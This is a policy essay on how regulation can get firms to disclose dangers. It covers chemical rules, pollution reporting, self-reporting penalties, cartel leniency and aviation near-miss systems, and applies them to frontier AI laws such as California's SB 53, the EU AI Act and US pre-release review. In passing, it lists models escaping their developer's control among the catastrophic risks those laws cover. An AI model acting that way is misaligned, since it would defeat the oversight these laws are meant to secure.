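REACH gives companies a much stronger reason to find out about dangers, because they can no longer keep a product on the market by remaining ignorant of its risks. In practice it works much like a mandatory testing rule, since few firms could accept the default of selling almost nothing. But a company may withdraw a safe chemical if the tests would cost more than the product earns, and the regulator can't tell from the withdrawal whether the chemical was dangerous.

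REACH also shifts the difficulty from getting companies to test chemicals to judging the data they submit. A company needs data that will get it through registration, which may not be the data that would best reveal a danger. In 2008, Karkkainen expected REACH to improve knowledge of chemicals but warned that the volume of submissions could cause backlogs or cursory reviews. A company could then get past the harsh baseline with a weak submission, like the seller in the earlier example who bought a test that every product passes.

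He also worried that REACH treated the review of a chemical as a one-time task. Once a company has registered a product, new research may do nothing for it except give the regulator a reason to reopen the case. A default that forces a firm to investigate before it enters the market doesn't necessarily keep it investigating afterwards. To preserve the incentive, the regulator would need to make approval expire or periodically require new evidence.

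### The Toxics Release Inventory

Unlike these harsh defaults, the Toxics Release Inventory is a plain disclosure duty, which makes it more like today's frontier AI laws. Under the program, which Congress created in 1986, businesses with at least ten employees in certain industries have to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the EPA puts the figures in a public database. By 2008, the list had about 650 chemicals. The law doesn't limit the releases, so a firm can comply by accurately reporting very large ones. It also doesn't offer firms a milder rule in return for evidence that their releases are harmless.

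The first reports surprised many company officers as well as regulators. According to Karkkainen, many said they hadn't known how much toxic pollution there was, because nobody had asked. So a disclosure duty can make firms find things out if it requires a specific figure.

Investors reacted too. Case (2001), in *The Law and Economics of Environmental Information as Regulation*, reviews a study by James Hamilton of 436 listed companies that had to report. On 19 June 1989, the day the EPA released the first figures, these companies lost an average of $4.1 million each in market value relative to what would normally have been expected. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

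This suggests that the share-price losses pushed companies to pollute less, but the 40 companies tended to pollute heavily for their size, so they may have had more room for cheap reductions. Some may also have reported an unusually bad first year and would have improved without pressure from investors.

Karkkainen cites an EPA figure showing that manufacturers' reported releases fell 59% between 1988 and 2006, counting only the chemicals they had to report throughout that period. Supporters saw this as proof that publicity could reduce pollution cheaply, and lawmakers applied the idea elsewhere.

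But the figures are a poor measure of danger. The Inventory counts pounds of chemicals, although a pound of one can be a thousand times more toxic than a pound of another, so a factory could lower its total by switching from a large amount of a mild chemical to a small amount of a very toxic one. The Inventory also doesn't show how many people a release reaches or how long the chemical lasts in the environment. And it leaves out cars, which in some places emit as much hazardous air pollution as industry.

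Companies can also lower one reported figure by shifting waste into another category. Case describes a study of chemical companies by Madhu Khanna and colleagues covering 1989 to 1994. After share-price losses, companies significantly reduced releases at their own sites but sent more waste elsewhere, so the total they generated hardly changed. The public probably still benefited, since much of this waste went to recycling or energy-recovery plants. But a reader who looked only at on-site releases would have thought the companies were producing much less waste.

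It is also hard to say how much of the reported decline the Inventory caused. Every state had to take part, so there are no American factories outside the program to use for comparison. National figures on these releases begin with the Inventory, so researchers can't check whether pollution was already falling. Other environmental laws and changes in industry may explain some of the drop.

More recent work is less optimistic about this approach. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* examines several programs, including the Inventory, and concludes that they have generally failed to meet their informational goals. It also finds that public persuasion and economic pressure don't change environmental behavior, and that disclosure rules show more promise when they work through legal mechanisms. The share-price studies don't fully support the finding about economic pressure, since they found at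 least some response to market pressure.

Roe's comparison between California and the other states supports the emphasis on law. Factories everywhere had to report their emissions of the listed chemicals, but only those in California also risked liability under Proposition 65. The extra 35-point fall there is a reasonable rough estimate of what the harsher rule added, but we can't tell from the comparison how much of the 50% drop elsewhere came from reporting alone.

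## When a firm reports its own failures

The pollution that factories report to the Toxics Release Inventory is mostly legal. Getting a firm to admit that it broke a rule is harder, because the admission can bring a fine that the firm might otherwise have escaped. Self-reporting rules are meant to encourage such admissions by reducing penalties for firms that come forward. American regulators and prosecutors use them for pollution, price-fixing and pilots' mistakes, among other things.

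### A smaller penalty that is certain

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell 1994) provides the standard model. Suppose a violation carries a fine F, and the authority catches a silent violator with probability p. Silence then costs the violator pF on average, so it will report if the penalty for reporting is no higher. With a fine of $1 million and a 10% chance of detection, silence costs $100,000 on average, so a firm will report if the penalty for reporting is $99,000.

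This discount barely weakens deterrence. Although the stated penalty for firms that report themselves looks very lenient, a firm deciding whether to break the rule expects to pay about $100,000 either way.

The authority gains because it no longer has to find the violators. Suppose there are 1,000 firms, 200 of which have broken the rule, and an inspection costs $5,000. Without self-reporting, the authority inspects 100 firms for $500,000 and catches about 20 violators. With self-reporting, all 200 violators report themselves, and the authority inspects 10% of the other 800 firms, which costs $400,000. The authority finds no violators in those 80 inspections, but it has to keep doing them because the chance of an inspection makes firms report.

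The savings depend on how the authority enforces the law. If it knows that someone caused a spill but not who, a confession saves the whole remaining cost of the investigation. If police have to watch a road anyway, a driver who admits to speeding saves them almost nothing. Reports also cost money to process. If handling each penalty costs $1,000, the authority in the example spends an extra $180,000 on paperwork to save $100,000 on inspections.

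Early reports can also limit the harm, which may matter much more than the cost of inspections. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) added cleanup to the model. Firms that report always clean up when it is worth doing, while firms that stay silent clean up only if caught. Suppose each violation is a leak, and a $50,000 repair prevents $300,000 of harm. Self-reporting gets all 200 leaks repaired instead of 20, for a net gain of $45 million.

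The reporting firm now has to pay for the repair, so the authority must charge it a smaller penalty. Staying silent costs the firm 10% of $1,050,000, or $105,000, so it will report only if the penalty is at most $55,000 on top of the $50,000 repair bill.

Innes also points out that the government can raise the penalty for silence at no cost and then deter the same violations with less enforcement. If the fine were $2 million, a 5% chance of detection would deter violations as well as a 10% chance does now, but only if the firm could pay the full fine.

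A high fine for a violation can discourage firms from reporting it if those that report must also pay the fine. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, gives the example of a tanker captain who spills oil. If the penalty for spilling is too heavy, he will keep quiet and hope that nobody traces the oil to his ship, which delays the clean-up. His incentive to report depends on how much lower the penalty is for a spill he reports than for one he hides.

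Evans, Gilpatric and Liu (2007) show in *Regulation with Competing Objectives, Self-Reporting, and Imperfect Monitoring* that charging firms for the pollution they report can force lawmakers to choose between preventing harm and learning about it. In their model, a firm decides how much to pollute and what share of the pollution to report, and an audit may uncover only part of the rest. A higher charge on reported pollution makes the firm pollute less but also report a smaller share. This underreporting is harmful when people could have avoided contaminated water had they known about it.

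### What a report costs besides the penalty

In the basic model, a firm that reports a failure pays only a penalty, s. In practice, victims may also sue and customers may leave once they learn of the failure, causing a further loss, C. The firm loses s + C for certain if it reports, but if it stays silent it loses F + C only with probability p, where F is the penalty for an unreported failure that is discovered. It therefore reports when s + C is at most p(F + C).

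Suppose the authority waives the whole penalty for a firm that reports, so s is zero. Suppose also that the fine for a silent firm is $1 million and C is $150,000. The firm reports only if p is at least 150,000 divided by 1,150,000, or about 13%. At a 10% chance of detection, silence has an expected cost of $115,000 and reporting costs $150,000, so the firm stays silent despite the full waiver. If exposure would cost the firm as much as the fine, it reports only if it thinks the chance of detection is at least 50%.

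Lawmakers can change each of these terms. In the table, $100,000 of the further loss comes from lawsuits and $50,000 from lost customers. Each row after the first adds one measure to the waiver.

| Measure | Average cost of silence | Cost of reporting | Does the firm report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver of the fine only | $115,000 | $150,000 | No |
| Whistleblower protection that raises detection to 15% | $172,500 | $150,000 | Yes |
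| An extra $400,000 penalty for concealment | $155,000 | $150,000 | Yes |
| Confidentiality that keeps the report from customers | $115,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| Immunity from lawsuits over reported violations | $115,000 | $50,000 | Yes |

Whistleblower protection makes employees more likely to reveal what a firm hides, but it can also give the firm another reason not to investigate itself. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, suggest reducing the fine to the extent that the firm's own audit helped the authority detect the violation. If auditing doubles the chance of detection from 10% to 20%, halving the fine means the firm can expect to pay no more in fines than if it had not audited.

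Hit-and-run laws penalize concealment by punishing drivers who fail to report an accident. Such a penalty needs to be large when detection is unlikely, and it gives a firm that has decided to stay silent more reason to hide the failure well. Heyes notes that a polluter could set up clean but useless parts of a plant for inspectors to visit.

Confidentiality and immunity reduce what a firm loses by reporting, but they harm other people. Customers who never see a report can't protect themselves, and victims lose compensation if the firm can't be sued. Immunity can also weaken deterrence. With no fine and no lawsuits, a violation costs the firm $50,000 instead of $115,000, so it has less reason to prevent one. The authority could restore the original deterrent by charging firms $65,000 when they report, but not if it has advertised complete immunity.

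Kaplow and Shavell also mention violators who don't know they have broken the law. A discount for self-reporting can't induce them to report. Other firms report even when staying silent would be more profitable. Heyes cites evidence that some reporting would continue without any enforcement, perhaps because some managers are honest or because employees and clients won't tolerate lying.

### The EPA's audit policy

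In the early 1990s, several firms discovered that practices they had thought harmless were causing illegal emissions, told regulators, and received large fines. Business groups complained, and some states responded by keeping internal audits out of court or giving firms immunity. The EPA adopted a narrower policy in 1995, which it revised in 2000.

EPA fines have two parts. One takes back what the firm gained by breaking the rule, such as the money it saved by not installing a filter, and the other punishes the firm. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, the EPA's self-audit policy waives the whole punitive part for a firm that finds a violation through systematic audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it within 60. A firm that meets the other conditions but found the violation some other way gets a 75% reduction in the punitive part. The policy excludes repeated violations and those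 that may cause serious harm.

The EPA presented the policy as a success because about 670 organizations had reported actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities by October 1999. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared 137 cases under the policy, containing about 3,400 violations, with cases from ordinary enforcement between 1994 and 1999. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the violations firms reported under the policy but only 17% of those the EPA found itself.

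One telephone company, GTE, disclosed 600 violations. In 511 of them, it had failed to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid.

A missing report can be serious, since firefighters need to know what is in a burning building. So Pfaff and Sanchirico also compared the fines the EPA would have imposed before any discount. The average was $5,674 per violation under the policy, against $17,800 in ordinary administrative cases and more than $500,000 in civil court cases. Fines are an imperfect measure of severity, but both comparisons suggest that self-reported violations tended to be less serious.

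The way the discount works may explain much of this. A firm that reports itself is excused the punitive part of the fine but still has to repay what it gained, so reporting makes financial sense only if the punitive share of the fine is greater than the chance of escaping detection. A firm that neglects a form saves little, so nearly all of its fine is punitive. GTE gained $52,264, and the EPA waived $2.38 million, or 98% of the total. Reporting would have made financial sense for GTE even if it thought the EPA had only a 3% chance of finding out. A firm that had saved a large sum by not treating its waste would have a much smaller share of its fine waived. It would also face a greater risk of private lawsuits.

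A less innocent explanation, which Pfaff and Sanchirico raise but can't test, is that firms may confess to small violations to make inspectors less interested in large ones. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the authority guards against this by continuing to inspect firms that admit to minor violations. Suppose a firm pays $100,000 if it reports the worst violation, $20,000 if it reports a minor one, and $1 million in total if it is caught lying. The authority should then inspect 10% of the firms that report nothing and about 8% of those that report the minor violation, so confessing to the minor violation should only slightly reduce a firm's chance of inspection.

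Some evidence suggests that EPA regulators were right to give relief to firms that reported their own violations. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators shifted enforcement away from firms that disclosed violations voluntarily, and that these firms then improved their compliance and environmental performance. In an earlier draft (Toffel and Short, 2008), facilities that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but the evidence was strong only for those with clean records. Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of those facilities, but did not significantly reduce it for facilities with poor records.

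So a regulator can still learn something about a firm from a trivial report. Toffel and Short describe disclosure as a costly signal, which a firm with worse things to hide would be less willing to send. This is another example of separation, although the regulator seems to need the firm's past record to read the signal properly. The improvement may also have other causes, since a firm that decides to audit itself has probably decided to take compliance in general more seriously. The evidence is also mixed. Among 178 chemical plants, emissions trends afterwards were much the same whether or not a plant had used the policy, and formal enforcement was the best predictor of reductions.

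### A race to confess

Antitrust leniency has a better reputation for exposing serious violations. Companies that secretly fix prices have a strong incentive to stay silent, and their customers often can't tell that anything is wrong. The US Justice Department has offered leniency since 1978, but it received only about one application a year until it revised the program in 1993. The revised program guarantees that the first qualifying company to report a cartel before an investigation begins, and its cooperating executives, will escape criminal prosecution. Applications then rose to more than one a month.

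Only the first company to confess gets this guarantee, so each cartel member has to worry that another will confess first. Suppose the authorities have a 10% chance of finding the cartel themselves and there is a 20% chance that another member confesses. The total chance of exposure is then 28%, well above the 13% needed in the earlier example. The offer of leniency therefore raises p as well as lowering s.

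Private lawsuits remained a problem, because American antitrust plaintiffs can normally recover three times their losses. In 2004, Congress limited a cooperating leniency recipient's liability to the actual damage from its own sales. In the model, this lowers C for the firm that reports but leaves it high for the others.

Leniency's effect on cartels is hard to measure because nobody can count the ones that remain secret. In a 2009 article, the economist Nathan Miller looked at the timing of discoveries. If leniency helps the authorities find cartels and discourages new ones, discoveries should jump after the reform and then fall below their old level. The American data showed roughly this pattern. From a model fitted to the data, he estimated that leniency had raised the detection rate by 62% and lowered the rate at which cartels formed by 59%. These estimates depend on the model, but they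 are better evidence than the number of leniency applications.

A company that has an accident on its own has no accomplice who might report it first. The closest equivalent is another party that knows about the accident, such as a supplier, customer or employee.

### Near misses and the pilots' reporting system

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a hill in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance allowed. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake at the same place and had narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

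A near miss like United's may break no rule, in which case there is no fine F to reduce in return for a report. Suppose that disclosing a near miss would cause $20,000 of embarrassment and that it has a 2% chance of coming out anyway. Silence costs the firm $400 on average, compared with $20,000 for reporting, so it will stay silent. A law could require the report and punish silence, but the penalty would have to be at least $980,000 to make reporting worthwhile. If confidentiality reduced the embarrassment of reporting to $1,000, a penalty of $30,000 would be enough.

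The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, is confidential and voluntary. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can report anything that seemed unsafe. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them, had started a similar program the year before, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licenses. NASA therefore collects the reports and removes the names before sharing the findings.

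The system also covers actual violations. The FAA won't fine a pilot or suspend their license for a violation it later discovers if the pilot sent a report within ten days, the violation was accidental, and the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years. Accidents and crimes don't qualify. NASA has received more than two million reports.

That number shows that people are willing to use the system, but not that it has made flying safer, since many other things improved over the same period. The reporters are also unusual in having a personal interest in safety, because a pilot who ignores a dangerous runway layout may have to land there again. And they are individuals, whereas most proposals for AI would have companies do the reporting.

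### Why fewer reports can mean more danger

The number of incidents a company reports depends on how many it has and what share of them it reports. Suppose one company has 100 incidents and reports 90, while another has 300 and reports 60. Judged by reports alone, the second looks safer. If it starts reporting half of its incidents, its count rises to 150 even though nothing has got worse. A regulator that counts a high number of reports against a firm encourages firms to report less.

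The absence of known violations is no better as a measure of compliance. Heyes cites a 1979 government report on sites officially listed as fully complying with air-pollution limits. The listing meant only that nobody had shown otherwise, and the report estimated that just 3% of the listed sites fully complied.

To interpret a count of reports, a regulator needs an independent estimate of how much goes unreported, which is sometimes possible to get. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites research estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA. But bird strikes leave physical traces, and several groups of people notice them. Near misses leave less evidence, so reports of them are more useful for what they describe than for their number.

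### Lessons for AI incident reporting

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, medicine and pesticides, to see how a system for general-purpose AI might work. They define an incident as an event that caused harm or could have, which includes near misses. They call a flaw in a system that hasn't yet led to such an event a hazard. A chatbot that would give dangerous medical advice if asked has a hazard. If a patient receives the advice but a nurse notices the mistake in time, that is a near miss.

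Wei and Heim's most important finding is that few reporting systems both teach an industry about its mistakes and punish those responsible. People won't confess to an agency that may fine them, and an agency that promises leniency is less able to hold companies to account. They suggest that governments may need separate systems. One could collect confidential accounts from people in the industry, as in aviation, and another could take complaints from the public, which could lead to an audit. This fits the model, in which the penalty attached to a report can't be both low enough to encourage candor and high enough to deter failures.

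They also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people, because no one group sees everything. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of aviation workers. In the wildlife data, air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had also reported. With AI, the developer may have the logs, a business customer may know how it set up the model, and the user may be the only one who knows about the harm.

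Public databases such as the AI Incident Database collect cases, but Wei and Heim find that these databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. Civil-society groups are the main contributors, with little involvement from industry or government. Eight of the nine industries have other reporting systems besides independent databases. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, though some American states have since passed their own.

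These comparisons show which designs other industries use, but not which ones prevent the most accidents. Some features, such as anonymity, may also be hard to copy. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a detailed account of a failure would often identify the company even without its name. Leaving out the details would protect the company but also remove much of what other developers could learn.

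## How AI laws make developers disclose capabilities and evaluations

Most of the laws that now apply to frontier AI developers order them to publish certain documents or send them to an authority, and set a fine for not complying. These laws contain neither a harsh default nor a reward for volunteering information. Since August 2025, the European Union has expected companies that signed its Code of Practice to follow it, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

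### What developers have to disclose

SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Its stricter duties apply only to "large" developers, meaning those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*).

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, works with outside parties and protects its model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could use to run the model). The risks include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks that a model carries out by itself, and models that escape their developer's control. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a report that describes the model's intended uses and restrictions and summarizes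 the risk assessments made under the framework and their results. The developer can black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security if published.

Every three months, a large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from using its models internally. The requirement covers systems that only company staff use, which regulators otherwise know least about.

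New York's law is much like California's but requires a more detailed framework. It also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar, and its audits will check whether developers comply with their own safeguards. The journalist Rebecca Kern told Broadband Breakfast that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed. That may be one reason the state laws rely on documents these two companies were already publishing in some form.

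The EU's AI Act covers developers that used at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, to train a model they offer in the EU. The Code of Practice explains how they can comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Signatories send their safety frameworks and a report on each new model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but the public may see only a summary.

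Confidential reporting gives developers fewer reasons to withhold information, because it keeps most of the details from rivals and plaintiffs. But it also prevents outside researchers from checking the claims. California's public reports allow that checking, but they give developers more reason to withhold details that rivals and plaintiffs could use.

EU law also has a disclosure gap that California has partly closed. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that kept its strongest model for its own researchers might therefore have to disclose less to the AI Office than to California.

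| Law | Main companies covered | What they disclose, and to whom | Does it require tests? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Framework and model reports to the public; internal-use summaries to the state | Only those in the developer's own framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California | A more detailed framework to the public | Much the same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
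| EU, AI Act and Code | 10²⁵ operations and a model on the EU market | Framework and model reports to the AI Office | Yes | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |

### Requiring tests and requiring descriptions of tests

Of the laws in the table, only the European rules directly require developers to test their models. The AI Act requires them to evaluate the most capable models, including by red-teaming. Under the Code, testers should have enough computing power and staff, the relevant documents and, where appropriate, a version of the model with minimal safeguards. The Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days before release. Developers should also bring in independent evaluators, unless a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

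The Code uses words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" throughout, so a developer can argue about how much testing is enough. But the AI Office can reply that a particular test was too weak to find the danger. California's officials would struggle to make that argument because SB 53 has no comparable standard.

Kodama and Chen describe SB 53 as requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks. That is fair, since a developer must write a framework that covers risk assessment and then follow it. But the developer chooses the tests, so it could adopt one like the test in the earlier example, which every product passed, and truthfully publish the result. The rule on internal use is even looser. It requires a summary of "any assessment", so a developer that has made no assessment need not send anything, unless it committed to an assessment in its framework.

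California can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. The threat of a fine makes the framework more believable, because the company can no longer quietly drop a commitment, but it also gives the company a reason to commit to less. Suppose one developer promises 20 tests for each new model and runs 18, while another promises five and runs all five. Only the first has broken the law, although it has probably learned much more. A cautious lawyer would advise both to promise five, or to describe their tests so vaguely that nobody could prove a breach.

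Publicity gives developers some reason not to promise too little in their frameworks. Researchers and journalists can compare frameworks, and they would notice if Anthropic or OpenAI cut a long one down to a page. New York's requirement for more detail should also help. But companies that published little before the law face the least pressure to promise much, and regulators have the most to learn from them.

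### What silence costs

A $1 million fine is small for a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, which earns that much in about 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of yearly revenue would be €600 million for a developer with revenue of €20 billion, or about 11 days' revenue.

Whether the fine makes candor the cheaper choice depends on what disclosure would cost. Suppose a developer has a bad test result, and publishing it would lead to $20 million in delays and lawsuits. If the developer hides the result and someone exposes it, the developer pays the $20 million anyway, plus the fine. The formula from the discussion of self-reporting then gives the chance of exposure at which disclosure becomes cheaper. (The table treats dollars and euros as equal.)

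| Fine for hiding the result | Amount | Chance of exposure that makes disclosure cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum | $1 million | 95% |
| New York's maximum for a later violation | $3 million | 87% |
| A tenth of the EU's maximum | €60 million | 25% |
| The EU's maximum | €600 million | 3% |

On these figures, California's fine would hardly change the decision of a company that cared only about money. The state might count several violations in one case, but even 20 would only lower the threshold to 50%. The clause that sets the fine also covers only large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has some duties under SB 53, such as reporting incidents, but this clause sets no penalty for ignoring them.

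The comparison leaves out other risks of staying silent. Many employees would know about a bad result, and SB 53 protects those in California who report violations. A company caught hiding a danger might also lose customers and face stricter laws. Some managers will comply simply because it is the law. Developers may therefore comply with SB 53 despite the low maximum fine, though the fine is probably not their main reason.

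The EU can also fine a developer that refuses to answer an information request, gives a misleading answer or denies the Commission access to a model. This makes a partial disclosure nearly as risky as none. But the Act sets only a maximum fine, and the Commission may hesitate to take €600 million from a company over one missing evaluation.

None of the state laws is a penalty default, because a developer that discloses nothing breaks the law. A developer also cannot get a lighter rule by disclosing more. Even if it proves that one model is harmless, it must produce the same documents for the next one.

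### Exits from the European rules

European law comes closer to a regulatory penalty default in a few places, including the AI Act's computing threshold. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can try to show that its model doesn't, and the AI Office can then exempt it.

The exemption should separate weak models from highly capable ones. A company that uses a huge amount of computing power to train a model that turns out to be weak has a strong reason to submit its test results and ask to leave the regime. A company whose model can find software flaws better than most experts would gain nothing by applying, because its own evidence would defeat the request. The regulator therefore learns mainly about the less worrying models through the exemption. Companies that remain in the regime disclose because the Act requires it.

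The treatment of developers that don't sign the Code works in a similar, though less obvious, way. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still show the Commission that it complies with the Act by "alternative adequate means". In its guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that such a company may get more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will understand less about how it complies.

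Staying outside is therefore lawful but less comfortable than signing. Suppose signing would cost a developer €30 million a year in extra evaluations and reports, while staying outside would cost €10 million for a gap analysis and €2 million to answer each request from the Commission. Signing would save money only if the developer expected more than ten requests a year.

Developers disclose information whether or not they sign the Code. Signatories use a standard format, while the others explain their own methods and answer questions. If the guidelines work as written, the AI Office may get more raw information from a company that doesn't sign than from one that does. Refusing to sign is also weak evidence of how dangerous a company's models are, because a company can refuse for legal or political reasons unrelated to its test results.

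The Commission could begin enforcing these duties only in August 2026, so extra requests posed little risk to a developer outside the Code before then. The burden of staying out now depends on how many requests the Commission sends and how closely it reads the answers. The guidelines specify only that a company "may" receive more requests, so a developer can't easily estimate this burden.

The Commission's harshest power is to make a developer restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion earns a quarter of it in the EU, and all its EU sales come from one model. Losing that market for six months would cost €2.5 billion in sales, about four times the largest fine it could face. Before ordering such a measure, the Commission can open a dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that deal with the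 risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

That looks a lot like a harsh rule with a negotiated exit, except that the harsh rule isn't yet in place. Unlike a new chemical under REACH, a new AI model can stay on sale until the Commission decides to act. The Commission also needs some reason for concern, and the developer may hold the best evidence. American chemical regulators had a similar problem before 2016, but the Commission is better placed because it can demand documents and test a model without first proving that the model is dangerous.

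### Informal clearance by the US government

No US federal law requires a developer to get approval before it releases a model, but in 2026 critics began to argue that the Trump administration had created a licensing system anyway.

The official documents describe a voluntary framework. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), the order told agencies to design a framework under which developers may ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those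 partners. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) quotes a clause stating that nothing in that section of the order authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The case for calling it licensing rests on later events. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) recounts that on 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it limited the release at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved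 a broad release.

The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank and a critic of the administration, but OpenAI's own statements support the main facts. They show that OpenAI changed a launch because officials asked it to, but not what would have happened if it had refused. The Center argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, which is plausible because OpenAI almost certainly knew about it. Still, the evidence covers only two companies in one summer. "Licensing" also suggests a general rule with known conditions, but few people know what the conditions are.

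The administration completed its framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic uncertainties, including which models the framework covers and who has seen it. (Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two don't independently support the licensing claim.) Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported that the big companies had read the framework, while open-source developers had largely not seen it.

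If the critics are right, this clearance is closer to a working penalty default than anything in the state laws, because a developer faces a delayed or restricted launch unless it lets officials examine the model. The incentive could be strong. If a new model would earn $5 million a day, the 12 days between OpenAI's limited preview and the reported approval would cost $60 million, or 60 times California's maximum fine. Access also lets the government run its own tests, which can reveal things the developer never looked for.

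A penalty default works only if the informed party knows what it has to show. A developer that hasn't read the framework can't tell whether its model is covered, which tests would satisfy officials or how long a review might take. It may disclose too little or release the model without asking. Officials can also use unpublished criteria to demand things unrelated to safety. Even the southern California landowners who complained of extortion were negotiating under a statute that stated the conditions for a permit. The Center suggests that an administration could hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's, or demand changes to a model's answers about politics.

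It is also unclear whether developers benefit from disclosing dangerous capabilities. In April, Anthropic announced that Mythos had dangerous hacking abilities and limited its release without a legal order. In June, Anthropic became subject to export controls. The announcement may not have been the reason, because Anthropic had also been in a dispute with the Defense Department since February, and the Center accepts that the action may have been legitimate. But another developer could reasonably conclude that revealing a dangerous capability invites restrictions, which would weaken the incentive to disclose one regardless of the official framework.

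Some members of Congress want to replace the informal arrangement with a legal requirement. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30 days. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations to release the model.

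The bill discourages developers from withholding their models from the agency, because a developer that does so can't lawfully release its model. However, if the agency doesn't finish in time, the developer can release the model anyway. Karkkainen's objection to automatic permits applies here, especially to a developer that expects a bad result. Regulators could reduce the problem by starting the clock only once the developer has supplied everything they need.

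### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the federal bill closest to the state laws. Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026. It grew out of a longer June draft, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the draft already contained rules on transparency, incident reports and outside verification, as well as a three-year limit on state laws.

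The FRONTIER Act uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but defines large developers mainly by their spending. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a "large" developer as one with at least $1 billion in AI development spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years. A company that had spent $2 billion and earned $60 million would qualify despite being far below California's revenue threshold. This makes sense because a model's danger doesn't depend on its sales. The strictest duties, including ongoing assessment by a licensed outside body, apply to companies with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue.

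All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. Large developers would also have to publish a framework, pay for a yearly audit and report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer to explain in its framework how it assesses whether each model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it uses the results to decide whether to release the model or use it internally. Like SB 53, the bill lets the company write the first draft. But within 180 days of enactment, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and then review them every year. If those requirements specified serious tests, a developer could no longer comply by promising very little. How much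 testing the law required would therefore depend heavily on the Under Secretary.

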